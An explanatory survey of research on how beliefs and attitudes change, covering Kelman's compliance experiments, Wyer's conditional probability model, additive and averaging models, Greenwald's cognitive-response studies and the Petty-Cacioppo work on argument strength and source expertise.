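# How beliefs change and resist change: persuasion, source credibility, social pressure and anticipated costs

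## What counts as a change of belief, and how it is measured

A person's belief changes when they come to hold a claim more firmly or less firmly, or stop holding it. Social psychologists have studied belief change by experiment since the 1940s, usually together with attitude change, and political scientists, economists and marketing researchers now study much the same questions. Much of this research starts from the observation that people often keep a belief after meeting sound evidence against it. The evidence alone cannot explain this, because people also respond to who is speaking, what their friends think and what they would lose by changing their minds.

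### Belief, attitude and persuasion

Philosophers have debated what a belief is for centuries without agreeing on a definition. *Toward A Cognitive Science Of Beliefs*, by Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer, reviews the debate. Many hold that believing a proposition is a mental stance of presuming it true. Others hold that it is a disposition to behave as if the proposition were true, so that believing it is raining just means being ready to say so or to pick up an umbrella. A few deny that beliefs exist. Sommer and colleagues define belief very broadly, to include any stored or generated information that helps perception, action or thought.

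Experiments on persuasion need a narrower definition of belief, so that a questionnaire can measure it. To believe a claim, in this sense, is to take it to be true, with a strength that can be stated as a probability from 0 to 1. The probability can show changes that a yes-or-no question would miss. If a woman's confidence that it will rain tomorrow drops from 0.9 to 0.6, her belief has changed a good deal, but she would answer "yes" both times if asked whether she expected rain.

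An attitude is how far a person is for or against something, and researchers often measure it as agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2005), in *Attitudes*, count hundreds of definitions of the term, but researchers have consistently measured it as an evaluation, meaning some degree of favour or disfavour. *The Psychology of Attitudes and Persuasion* also treats evaluation as the constant element.

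Suppose a woman reads in a leaflet that the well in her village contains more arsenic than the law allows. Whether it does is a matter of belief, which a laboratory can check, while whether she favours closing the well is an attitude, which a laboratory can't check. One can change without the other, since she may accept the arsenic figure entirely and still oppose closure because the next clean water is an hour's walk away. Albarracin and colleagues make much the same distinction, noting that people from quite different groups will agree that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius, whereas political or aesthetic preferences vary from person to person. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. People agree closely about who is physically attractive, for instance, and one could even define an attitude as the belief that a thing is good. They keep the terms apart because beliefs and attitudes have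 different properties and often different consequences.

Persuasion is a deliberate attempt to change a belief or attitude by communication, whether or not it succeeds. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* also includes attempts to change behaviour. The persuadee is the person whose belief or attitude the persuader tries to change. If a neighbour's offhand remark happens to change the woman's mind about the well, he has not persuaded her in this sense, because he was not trying to.

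### Saying without believing

Compliance is saying that one agrees without changing one's private belief, and to an observer it can look exactly like a change of mind. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, writes that people comply to gain a reward or approval from someone, or to avoid punishment or disapproval.

Herbert Kelman had separated the two experimentally half a century earlier, in his doctoral work at Yale. *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (Kelman, 1953) describes an experiment with 246 pupils in nine seventh-grade classes in New Haven. Most children of that age preferred "fantastic hero" comic books such as Superman to jungle comic books such as Tarzan, but a visiting speaker argued that the jungle stories made better reading. The pupils then wrote short essays giving their own views. Three classes were offered no reward. Three others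 were told that agreeing with the speaker could win a reward, but that only a few of them would get it. In the last three, everyone who agreed was promised the reward.

Kelman measured private attitudes separately from the essays. Once before the talk and again a week later, after it, the pupils looked through twelve comic stories and rated each on a five-step scale from "very good" to "very bad" reading for younger children. Pupils with the assured reward agreed with the speaker most often in their essays, but the ratings shifted most in the classes where the reward was unlikely, even among pupils in those classes who had written against the speaker. A girl in one of the assured-reward classes could thus write that hero stories were bad for eight-year-olds, collect her reward, and a few days later rate the same kind of story "good reading", without ever having changed her attitude.

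Kelman gave each treatment to whole classes, a weakness that recurs in this literature. The experiment therefore compares three classes with three others, and pupils in the same class share friends, a teacher and a mood. However, he balanced the groups for the pupils' ability and for the pair of experimenters who ran the session, which removes two of the more obvious alternative explanations.

A second test of the same distinction, published by Kelman in 1958, had Black college freshmen listen to one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as controlling rewards and punishments, one as attractive, one as credible, and the fourth as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one while the speaker could observe their answers, one after they were only reminded of the speaker, and one with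 neither observation nor a reminder. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed agreement only under observation, while those who had heard the credible speaker showed it on all three questionnaires. An experimenter can therefore look for compliance by checking whether agreement disappears when nobody with power over the person is watching.

### How change comes about

Persuasion is one of three routes by which beliefs change. The second is consciousness raising, a practice of activist and political groups in which people discuss their own experiences and come to see a shared cause behind what each had thought was a private problem. In the village, a few women talking at a kitchen table might discover that their children all have the same skin complaint. The third route is experience of outcomes, in which people learn from the success or failure of acting on their beliefs. For example,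 the woman switches to bottled water for half a year, the complaint clears up, and she thinks differently about the well. The routes overlap in practice, since an organiser who calls the kitchen meeting with a conclusion already in mind is also persuading the others.

On any of these routes, the outcome depends on more than the strength of the evidence. The woman will probably take the same figures more seriously from the county laboratory than from a firm that sells filters, which is the effect of the source. If her neighbours all drink the water without worry, social pressure works against the leaflet, either because she takes their calm as evidence (informational influence) or because she wants to stay on good terms with them (normative influence). The consequences she expects also matter, since accepting the figures may mean accepting that her house is worth half what she paid. She may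 also lack the ability to act on the new belief, because she has no other water to use.

These conditions differ in kind, and responding to them is not always irrational. A filter company has a reason to exaggerate, so discounting its leaflet is sensible. The neighbours' calm is evidence, though weak. The price of the house has no bearing on the amount of arsenic. Ability to act is harder to classify. *Stories in Action* describes a model in which a person's attitude, perceived norms and perceived control over an action together determine whether she intends to do it. The model concerns intentions, so showing that people also resist *believing* what they can do nothing about would require separate evidence.

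### The Yale programme

Persuasion became an experimental subject largely through Carl Hovland, a Yale psychologist who tested persuasive material on American soldiers for the US Army during the Second World War. One of those experiments compared messages that gave only one side of a case with messages that gave both. Which kind worked better depended on the audience. The two-sided version did better with educated men and with men who initially disagreed, while the one-sided version did better with less educated men who already agreed.

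After the war Hovland set up a research programme at Yale with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Its plan followed a formula of the political scientist Harold Lasswell: who says what to whom, with what effect. Experimenters could vary each part of the formula while holding the others constant. They could give two groups the same article under different authors' names, or give the same speech to two audiences, and compare the results. Kelman's comic-book study belonged to this programme and shared its vocabulary. Hovland had trained as a learning theorist, and Shepard recounts in *Carl Iver Hovland* that Hovland's dissertation concerned how a response learned to one stimulus weakens as the stimulus grows less like the original. Kelman was asking a version of the same question, whether the answer a pupil gave in the essay would carry over to a different room, adult and form.

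The programme produced a framework more than a theory. It identified factors to study but did not rank them or explain how they combine. Later researchers adopted its method more completely than any other part of it.

### Measuring a change

In the basic design, researchers ask people to rate their agreement with a statement, randomly assign them to a treated group or a control group, show the treated group the message, and ask both groups to rate the statement again. Without random assignment, the people who chose to see the message might already have been wavering, and researchers would credit the message with a change that would have happened anyway.

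Say the treated group's average rises from 50 to 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the control group's rises from 50 to 52. The effect of the message is the difference between the two changes:

(60 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points.

A percentage point (pp) is one point on the 0 to 100 scale. Without the control group, the researcher would have reported 10.

Ratings can change even in a control group. In *The Neural Basis of Changing Social Norms through Persuasion*, participants rated their agreement with 48 social norms and 48 beliefs twice, with no attempt at persuasion in between. Agreement with the norms rose by an average of 0.141 points, a small but statistically significant shift, while agreement with the beliefs hardly changed (0.029). Because this drift can differ between kinds of statement even within one experiment, researchers cannot correct for it using a figure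 from another study.

Because studies use different scales, researchers often report a standardised effect size, which is the effect divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's ratings spread around the average. If the SD in the example is 20 points, the effect is 8 / 20 = 0.4 SD. This makes studies comparable, but the standardised effect also depends on how much people's ratings vary. In a group of like-minded people with an SD of 10, the same 8-point effect would be 0.8 SD.

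*Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* gives an idea of how large a realistic effect is. The researchers randomly assigned 1,000 climate sceptics to read one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or one of two control articles. An index of four outcomes (beliefs, support for policies, actions and a donation to an NGO) rose by 0.072 SD relative to the control group. Belief in the urgency of climate change rose by 0.230 SD, which accounted for most of the rise in the index. On a scale with an SD of 20 points, these effects would be about 1.4 and 4.6 points. Reading one article modestly changed what sceptics believed, but had much less effect on what they supported or did. Reporting only the index or only the belief would have given a rather different impression.

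An average also doesn't show how the change was spread across people. An effect of 8 percentage points may mean that everyone shifted by 8 points, or that one person in ten shifted by 80 and the rest did not change. The difference matters to anyone worried about persuasion at scale, or hoping for it.

A rating of how persuasive a message is records a person's opinion of the message, and she can admire an argument without changing her belief. *Can I Influence You?* explains that researchers use such ratings because measuring actual persuasion takes more of the participants' time and more resources, and because other influences can affect the result. A study of whether a healthy-eating programme worked, for example, may require participants to keep food diaries, which are tedious and often unreliable.

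### What can go wrong

Participants may give the answer they think the researcher wants. A control group does not solve this problem, because someone who has just read an article on the dangers of climate change can guess what the researcher hopes to see, while someone who has read about an unrelated subject cannot. The difference between the groups then includes some compliance along with any real change. Kelman guarded against a version of the problem by making the persuasion session as different as possible from the rating sessions. Two men ran the persuasion session with the teacher out of the room, a woman ran the rating sessions with the teacher present, and nobody at either kind of session mentioned the other. It also helps to use measures that require participants to give something up, such as money, because people are less likely to do that just to be polite.

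Dropout does its damage more quietly. Imagine 100 people in a treated group, 80 of whom rate a claim at 55 and 20 at 30, for an average of 50. The message changes nobody, but it irritates the 20 sceptics and they quit. The average of those who remain is 55, and the message appears to have worked. Comparing each remaining person with her own earlier rating removes this particular illusion. It does not remove the deeper difficulty, which is that the people who stayed may be the ones whom the message was able to move. In Kelman's study a number of pupils missed a session or left a questionnaire unfinished, and he analysed fewer than the original 246. The climate experiment ended with 935 of its 1,000 sceptics, after the researchers applied exclusion rules fixed in advance and removed people with missing answers. A loss of that size is tolerable if it falls evenly on both groups, and a reader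 should look for the number in each. (How many participants a study needs in the first place is a matter of evaluation design.)

Finally, effects fade, partly because of how people produce ratings. Albarracin and colleagues point out that people often have no stored opinion to report, so they form one on the spot from whatever is in mind. Just after a message, that includes the message. *Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last* describes the usual experiment as an exposure of seconds to minutes, or a few pages of text, with a follow-up hours or days later; only a few studies have waited several weeks. In its own study of people who read *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a book about food, some attitude changes lasted a year and others did not. If the treated group in the worked example has slipped back from 60 to 55 a month later, and the control group is still at 52, the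 effect has fallen from 8 pp to 3. Both numbers are correct, but a report that gives only the first shows only how people answer while the message is fresh in their minds.

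## How a piece of evidence moves a belief: inference and weighting models

A control group lets researchers measure how much a message changed a belief, but not how people arrived at the new belief. Psychologists have tried to explain this process by treating belief change as a calculation. In one family of models, a person works out how likely a claim is from how likely she thinks another claim is. In the other, she adds or averages the values of the considerations she has in mind.

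### The conditional inference model

Dana doubts that her town's tap water is safe. She has heard second-hand that an independent laboratory tested it and found nothing above the legal limits, but she is not sure the report exists.

William McGuire, a social psychologist, proposed in 1960 that beliefs hang together roughly like syllogisms: someone who believes A, and believes that B is true if A is, should also believe B. Robert Wyer later pointed out that B might be true for some other reason, and added a second syllogism for the case in which A is false. Wyer and Albarracin (2005), in *Belief formation, organization, and change*, set out the resulting equation, here with B as the conclusion:

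P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

P(B|A) stands for how likely Dana would think B if she were sure of A, and P(B|not A) for how likely she would think it if she were sure A was false. Let A be the claim that the laboratory found the water within the limits, and B the claim that the water is safe. Dana gives A a probability of 0.5. If she were sure of the report she would be 0.9 confident in the water, because laboratories do not test for everything. Without any such report she would be at 0.3. Her belief that the water is safe is therefore

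0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

Then a friend shows her a copy of the report, and P(A) rises to 0.8:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives a simpler rule, provided the two conditional beliefs stay where they were. The change in P(B) is the change in P(A) multiplied by the difference between P(B|A) and P(B|not A), which for Dana is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. That difference measures how much the report matters to her. If she suspected the old pipes in her own house, she might put P(B|A) at only 0.5, and the same copy of the same report would then raise her belief by just 0.06. A persuader who kept proving to her that the report was real would be working on the wrong number. Even complete proof could take her no higher than P(B|A). (A trusted source matters in this scheme mainly because it raises P(A).)

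*The Proposition-Probability Model* (2002) applies similar reasoning to advertising. It divides an advertisement's argument into claims, data and the conditional rules that connect them, and relates acceptance of the message to how strongly the audience believes each part.

### Wyer's tests

Wyer (1970), in *Quantitative prediction of belief and opinion change*, gave 49 undergraduates descriptions of nine invented situations, each about an event A and its relation to an event B. The first part of each description was meant to make A seem unlikely and the second to make it seem more likely. The students estimated the probabilities after each part. The equation accurately predicted both their belief in B and how much that belief changed, and it did better than McGuire's 1960 model.

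Five years later, *Functional measurement methodology applied to a subjective probability model of cognitive functioning* (Wyer, 1975) reported a finer test. Wyer told 54 undergraduates how common a gene was and how often people with and without it had some attribute. They then judged how likely a hypothetical person was to have the attribute. Their beliefs multiplied together much as the equation requires, with a small but reliable misfit. The students seemed to give P(B|not A), the probability of having the attribute without the gene, less weight the larger it was.

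Wyer and Albarracin report that, across this research, the equation's predictions are typically within 0.05 of the belief people state. Dana's answer would probably fall between 0.73 and 0.83. The equation has no adjustable constants, which is unusual in psychology, where a model with two or three of them can be made to fit many different results.

However, a good fit shows only that people's stated beliefs are roughly consistent with one another, not that anyone multiplies probabilities to form them. If Dana's numbers followed the laws of probability, the equation would hold however she arrived at them.

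Wyer and Jon Hartwick examined the process more directly. They had people read a jumbled list of statements, some causally related, such as one about heavy trucks destroying road surfaces and one about a lower weight limit for cargo. Some readers then judged how likely the lower limit was. Days later, recalling the statement about the limit helped them recall the one about road damage. Readers who had instead judged how likely the road damage was showed no such link. These results are what we would expect if people asked to judge a claim look for a reason it might be true, and they suggest that this search produces A when nobody supplies it.

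People also seem to make their beliefs more consistent once they notice a conflict between them. In an experiment that Wyer and Albarracin describe, participants stated related beliefs in two sessions a week apart, and their answers fitted the equation better the second time. McGuire had called this the Socratic effect, since questions alone produce the change. But a later experiment found the effect only when people stated the conclusion before the premises, and another found it among Western but not Asian participants.

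### Beliefs joined by "and" or "or"

Other formulas from probability theory fit people's beliefs less well than the conditional equation does. Wyer and Albarracin take this as a reason to think that the equation describes something more specific than a general ability to follow the laws of probability.

The probability that two independent claims are both true is the product of their separate probabilities. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) describes a 1976 study in which Wyer asked people how likely someone was to have each of two attributes, and how likely they were to have both. People's estimates for "both" rose and fell with the product but were consistently too high.

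Nilsson and colleagues found the same pattern with marbles. Twenty-nine students in Basel learned how common solid and striped marbles were in each of five boxes by watching a computer draw from them. Their estimates were too high by an average of 0.03 for a single box and 0.18 for two boxes together. About half of the joint estimates broke the rule that two things cannot both happen more often than either of them does. A second round of practice improved the students' ranking of the joint events but hardly reduced the overestimates.

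For most of the students, a weighted average that put most of the weight on the less likely event fitted better than multiplication. If two events have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, for example, multiplying gives 0.40. An average with a weight of 0.8 on the less likely event gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is higher than the probability of the less likely event.

People make similar errors with "or". Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, asked people to rank events by likelihood, including events of the form "A or B", which must be at least as likely as either A or B alone. In their second study, with 174 students, over 80 per cent of the rankings put "A or B" below at least one of its parts. Writing "A or B, or both" made no difference, so the errors did not arise because students read "or" as excluding both. Most rankings placed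 "A or B" between A and B, as they would if the students had averaged the two likelihoods.

*A model of conditional probability judgment* offers a rival explanation, in which people follow probability theory but with random error that cancels out in some formulas and distorts the answers to others. Such an account could explain why one equation fits well and another badly. Nilsson and colleagues checked a version of it by asking each question twice. Students who gave less consistent answers did not make more errors with "both", which counts against random error as the cause, although a correlation across fewer than thirty people is a weak test.

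The errors matter for persuasion because many arguments need more than one premise. Suppose the friend's argument works only if the laboratory tested properly and nothing has changed since, and Dana gives each premise a probability of 0.7. If the premises are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.49. Someone who averages the two probabilities will be about 0.7 confident that both are true, and will think the argument is much stronger than it is.

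### Adding and averaging

The conditional equation represents only one piece of evidence explicitly and combines everything else that bears on the water in P(B|not A). Linear models instead give each consideration its own term.

The best known is due to Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, and it predicts an attitude from a set of beliefs:

attitude = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + b₃e₃ + …

Each b is the strength of a belief that the object has some attribute, and each e is how good or bad the person considers that attribute. Suppose Dana rates attributes from −3 to +3 and is thinking about drinking tap water. She believes with strength 0.6 that it is safe (+3), 0.9 that it is cheap (+1) and 0.7 that it tastes of chlorine (−2). Her attitude is 1.8 + 0.9 − 1.4 = 1.3. When the report raises her belief in safety to 0.78, the sum rises to 1.84. The conditional equation thus supplies one of the beliefs in the sum.

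Only beliefs that come to mind affect an attitude. If nobody had mentioned chlorine, Dana's attitude after the report would have been 3.24, even though she would have known the same things about the water. Albarracin and Wyer also found signs of a threshold. On their account, people first judge whether an argument is likely to be true, and let it affect their attitude only if it seems likely enough.

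Norman Anderson, a psychologist who studied how people combine information, argued that they average:

judgement = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here s is the value of each piece of information and w is its weight, while s₀ and w₀ are the value and weight of the person's initial opinion. The two rules give different results when a persuader adds a weak argument to a strong one. For example, suppose Dana starts at 0 and every item has a weight of 1. The laboratory report has a value of 8, and the remark that the water looks clear has a value of 2.

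| What Dana hears | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The report alone | 8 | 8 / 2 = 4.0 |
| The report and the remark | 10 | 10 / 3 = 3.3 |
| The report and a second argument worth 8 | 16 | 16 / 3 = 5.3 |

If people add, a persuader should use every favourable point she has, but if they average, an argument helps only when its value is above the judgement the person has already reached. Under averaging, the remark about clear water therefore does harm, though it favours the water, while any point worth more than 4 would have raised Dana's judgement.

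Experiments do not settle whether people add or average evidence. In a 1979 study, people valuing a used car averaged its listed price and another person's opinion, giving the opinion more or less weight depending on its source. In a 1996 experiment that Wyer and Albarracin describe, some participants wrote either three or seven arguments for a position, and others read those arguments. Readers favoured the position more after seven arguments than after three, which fits adding, and also fits averaging if the extra arguments were about as good as the rest. The writers, however, favoured the position less after producing seven, apparently because they had found it hard to think of so many, and neither formula accounts for that difficulty.

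### Do people move in the direction of the evidence?

All of these models let people with opposed views respond to the same message in the same direction. The political scientist Alexander Coppock tested whether they do in a series of randomised experiments that gave Americans information about political issues, reported in *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022). There were 23 experiments, according to *Alexander Coppock*, a profile on the site of the research network EGAP. Coppock's main claim is that everyone updates in the same direction and by about the same amount. He says messages rarely or never push people the opposite way.

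In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby report two experiments, one with elites and one with the general public, though neither group was a random sample. They randomly assigned people to read newspaper opinion pieces and then followed them over time. Across five pieces, readers' attitudes shifted towards the author's position by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, or roughly 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The shift lasted at least a month. Attitudes on issues that a piece did not discuss barely changed, so the pieces had not just made readers more agreeable. Coppock and colleagues found only limited evidence that the effect differed by party. The climate sceptics in the previous section also shifted towards the articles they read, but by less.

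The conditional equation can produce parallel movement. Suppose that, whatever the laboratory found, Dana's neighbour trusts the water less than she does. His P(B|A) is 0.7 and his P(B|not A) is 0.1, so his belief starts at 0.40 when his P(A) is 0.5. When his P(A) rises to 0.8, his belief rises to 0.58, a gain of 0.18, the same as Dana's. But this depends on him drawing the same inference from the report as she does. If he thought the town ordered tests only when it had something to hide, proof of the test could lower his confidence in the water without any error of logic.

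Simple averaging does less well. If the report argues for a value of 1 and carries a fifth of the total weight, each person moves a fifth of the distance to it. Dana moves by 0.08, but her neighbour, who starts further away, moves by 0.12. Fishbein and Ajzen proposed a different rule, under which people reject messages that lie too far from what they already think. In its basic form, the change is D × (1 − D), where D is the distance between belief and message. Dana, at a distance of 0.4, would move by 0.24, while someone who started at 0.10 would move by only 0.09. Parallel updating is hard for both rules to explain, but it doesn't refute either. Averaging can still account for it if people give more weight to their existing views when those views oppose the message, since that would reduce the change in those who start furthest from it.

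Parallel movement also leaves the disagreement between groups unchanged. If one group goes from 30 to 38 and another from 70 to 78, the gap is still 40 points. The experimenters gave people the article to read, but in ordinary life the people who most disagree with an opinion piece may never open it.

### What people remember

If Dana calculates her belief from evidence stored in memory, a researcher who knew what she remembered of the report should be able to work out what she believes. Wyer and Albarracin conclude from earlier experiments that the researcher probably could not. What people can recall when they state a belief is a poor guide to how the message affected them.

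The calculation might still take place earlier. Dana could revise her belief while reading, store the result, and forget the figures, so that a month later she is still at 0.78 but remembers only that there was a report. The arithmetic could then still describe how her belief changed, but a researcher could not recover its inputs by testing her memory. Reading the report might not reveal them either, because she may have had thoughts of her own, such as wondering on the second page who paid for the test. According to Wyer and Albarracin, people's later beliefs reflect thoughts like this, which they have as they take in a message.

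## The thoughts a message provokes

Dana wondered who had paid for the test, though nothing in the laboratory report prompted the question. Her friend, reading the same page, may have thought instead of a cousin who works at the laboratory and is very careful. Psychologists call these thoughts cognitive responses. A message provokes them in its receiver, and they support or oppose what it claims. If such thoughts affect belief, two people can understand and remember a text equally well and still come away with different views.

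### From exposure to judgement

Hovland's group at Yale treated persuasion largely as a kind of learning, and William McGuire turned that idea into a series of steps. In a version that includes cognitive responses, Dana has to come across the report (exposure), look at it instead of her phone (attention) and work out what it claims (comprehension). As she does this, she has thoughts of her own, and some of them stay in memory. Weeks later, when she fills a glass or answers a questionnaire, she judges the water from whatever she recalls. Persuasion can fail at any step. If each of the six steps has a 0.8 chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance of completing all six is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26.

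McGuire reduced the sequence to two factors. Reception covers attention and comprehension, and yielding is the acceptance of what one has understood:

P(change) = P(reception) × P(yielding, given reception)

A trait can affect the two factors of the product in opposite directions. For example, readers who know more chemistry follow more of a technical article about water treatment, but they also spot its gaps more easily.

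| Reader's knowledge of chemistry | Reception | Yielding | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The reader in the middle is the easiest to persuade, so a graph of persuasion against knowledge looks like an upside-down U. But the shape depends on the article. If a leaflet made the same case so simply that all three readers had a reception of 0.9, their chances of change would be 0.72, 0.45 and 0.18, and the reader who knew least would be the easiest to persuade.

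This flexibility is useful, but it also makes the model hard to refute. With freely chosen numbers, the model can produce a rising line, a falling line or a hump, so it explains little unless researchers measure reception and yielding separately.

### Learning the message or learning one's own reply

In *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change*, Greenwald (1968) doubted that learning a message's arguments leads people to accept it, because how well people remember a message is a poor guide to how much it persuades them.

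He tested the idea by controlling what people learned. Fifty-five students read six arguments for American foreign aid and six against it. Some rehearsed only the favourable arguments, some only the unfavourable ones, and the rest all twelve. The students who rehearsed one side remembered an average of 3.0 of those arguments and only 0.3 of the others, but the three groups did not differ detectably in their opinion of foreign aid, either at once or a week later. Other students read only one side, and their opinions did differ according to which side they had read. Knowing that the other side had a respectable case seems to have been enough to offset the rehearsed arguments, even for students who could recall almost none of that case. But each group had fewer than twenty students, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

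Greenwald proposed that a message changes people's attitudes through the thoughts they have in response to it. In his account, someone who hears an argument relates it to what she already knows and feels, and in doing so rehearses thoughts that the speaker never expressed. Her attitude shifts towards the speaker's position if most of these thoughts support it, and may shift away if most oppose it. Greenwald did not claim to have invented the idea, and he quoted earlier versions from Hovland's wartime research and Kelman's comic-book study.

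An experiment by Greenwald and Rosita Albert supports the proposal. About 180 students each made up five arguments for an assigned side of a debate over whether college should prepare people for a career or give them a general education. Each then spent about as long studying another student's arguments for the opposite side. Every set of arguments was also given to another student to study, so the students' own arguments and the ones they studied were equally good on average. The students ended up favouring the side they had argued for, and they remembered far more of their own arguments than of the other student's. Greenwald noted that the experiment did not show why people's own arguments persuade them more. People may remember their own arguments better, trust them more because they came up with them, or choose arguments that suit what they already care about.

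### Listing thoughts

To study cognitive responses, researchers need some record of them. The usual method is thought listing, in which people write down what they are thinking about an issue, one idea at a time, and then they or independent judges mark each thought as favourable, unfavourable or neutral towards the message. A simple index of the result is

(favourable − unfavourable) / (favourable + unfavourable)

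which runs from −1 to +1. If Dana lists four thoughts in favour of the report, one against it and one about lunch, her index is (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. The lunch does not count. Neither does the total number of thoughts, so a person with a single favourable thought scores 1, the same as a person with ten.

Greenwald and his colleague Dallas Cullen used a weighted version, in which people also rated from 1 to 3 how strongly each thought supported its side. If Dana rates her one objection 3 and each of her favourable thoughts 1, the index falls to (4 − 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.14. That may describe her state of mind better, since one serious doubt about who funded a test can outweigh several mild reassurances.

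Cullen's students read a text of about 250 words containing twelve arguments for career-oriented education, and then listed their thoughts. Most of what they wrote did not come from the text. In one experiment, with 48 students, Cullen had also measured opinions beforehand. After allowing for those, the index of thoughts students generated themselves correlated with their final opinion at 0.39, while the index of thoughts taken from the text correlated at only 0.06. Greenwald acknowledged that part of this gap may be an artefact. Nearly all the thoughts taken from the text favoured the same side, and a measure that hardly varies cannot correlate strongly with anything.

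In a further study, Greenwald's student Robert Love had 68 students read a short case either for making Puerto Rico a state or for electing the Secretary of State by popular vote, and write a one-sentence reaction to each of its three main points. After allowing for initial opinion, the balance of favourable and unfavourable reactions correlated with later opinion at 0.52 on average, and memory for the main points at 0.03. This result is more striking but needs more caution, because Love measured later opinion by thought listing too, and many of the thoughts students listed were the reactions they had already written. The 0.52 is therefore partly a correlation between the students' reactions and the same reactions written out again.

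A deeper objection to the whole method is that listed thoughts may be justifications people produce afterwards for a view they hold on other grounds. Someone who dislikes a proposal because her brother-in-law favours it can still list respectable objections when a researcher asks for her thoughts. In Cullen's experiment, opinions measured *before* the message correlated at 0.71 with the balance of all the thoughts that students listed after it. Greenwald even suggested using thought listing to measure opinions. That is a sensible use, but if the list measures an opinion, it cannot also be evidence of what caused that opinion, so an experimenter who wants to show that thoughts change attitudes has to change the thoughts.

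### Interrupting the thoughts

Distraction offers a way to do that. Researchers in the 1960s noticed that distracted people are sometimes easier to persuade, which is odd if persuasion depends on learning the message. The finding is consistent with McGuire's product, because a distracted listener may take in less of a speech but also have less opportunity to argue with it. Another explanation was that people who put up with a distraction to hear a speech persuade themselves that it was worth the effort.

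Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock tested these explanations in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976). Students listened to a recorded message while keeping track of X's on a screen, and the experimenters made the task harder for some students by showing the X's more often. Some students heard weak arguments that were easy to rebut, and others heard strong arguments that were hard to rebut. Distraction increased agreement with the weak arguments and reduced agreement with the strong ones.

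The result makes sense if distraction interrupts whatever thoughts the listener would otherwise have had. Say that a weak message normally provokes one favourable thought and four unfavourable ones, for an index of −0.6. If the task leaves time for only one of each, the index rises to 0. A strong message that normally provokes four favourable thoughts and one unfavourable one would fall from +0.6 to 0 for the same reason. If distraction simply stopped people from taking in the message, both versions should have lost support, and if people were justifying their effort, both should have gained it. This is better evidence than any correlation, because the experimenters decided who would be distracted. (Whether a chatbot that produces long answers in seconds similarly leaves people less room to counterargue is a question for experiments with language models.)

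### When arguments matter and when the source does

Most people ignore a good deal of what they hear because it does not concern them. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) examined how this lack of personal relevance affects persuasion in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*.

They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the psychology department was helping to rate the broadcast quality of recorded policy statements. Every student heard the same man argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Half were told that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and half that it would come in ten years. Half were told that the recording was based on a report by a local high school class, and the others that the report came from the Carnegie Commission on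 Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. Finally, half heard eight strong arguments, such as evidence that the exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities, and half heard eight weak ones, such as that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

The averages below are in standardised units, with higher numbers meaning more support for the exam. Eighteen students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

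| | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, non-expert source | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, non-expert source | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Averaged over the two sources, the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones was about 1.1 units when the exam was due next year and only 0.3 when it was ten years away. The expert source's advantage was about 0.1 unit for the earlier exam and 0.7 for the later one. It seems that students who might have to sit the exam judged the arguments for it, while the others relied more on who was making them.

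The pattern is clear, but the evidence for some parts of it is stronger than for others. With about 18 students in each group, the change in the effect of expertise only just reached statistical significance. Students who heard the non-expert source argue for a distant exam still gave the strong arguments 0.52 units more support than the weak ones. That difference was not statistically reliable, but it does not look much like indifference to arguments. Only two of the eight groups differed reliably from the students who had heard no message, and both had heard strong arguments for an exam due next year.

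Students remembered more of the strong arguments, but how much they remembered was again almost unrelated to how much they agreed, as Greenwald would have expected. Those who heard strong arguments also rated the source's qualifications higher, at 7.6 out of 11, against 4.9 for those who heard weak ones. This difference was larger than the one Petty and colleagues produced by changing the source from a school class to the Carnegie Commission. Listeners evidently used the arguments to judge the source, as well as using the source to judge the arguments.

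The students did not list their thoughts, so the experiment shows which information affected their attitudes and leaves the thinking to be inferred.

### What makes an argument strong?

Petty and colleagues chose their arguments by pretesting them on other students. They took the strong arguments from a set that had provoked mostly favourable thoughts, and the weak ones from a set that had provoked mostly counterarguments. This ensures that the two messages differ, but it comes close to defining a strong argument by its effect. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002) likens the resulting claim, that strong arguments persuade people who think about them, to the claim that bachelors are unmarried, which is true by definition.

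The objection is only partly right. If a strong argument is defined as one that provokes favourable thoughts when people attend to it, then it is no discovery that attentive people find it more convincing. But the definition doesn't guarantee that this advantage will shrink when the exam is ten years away or when X's flashing on a screen distract people.

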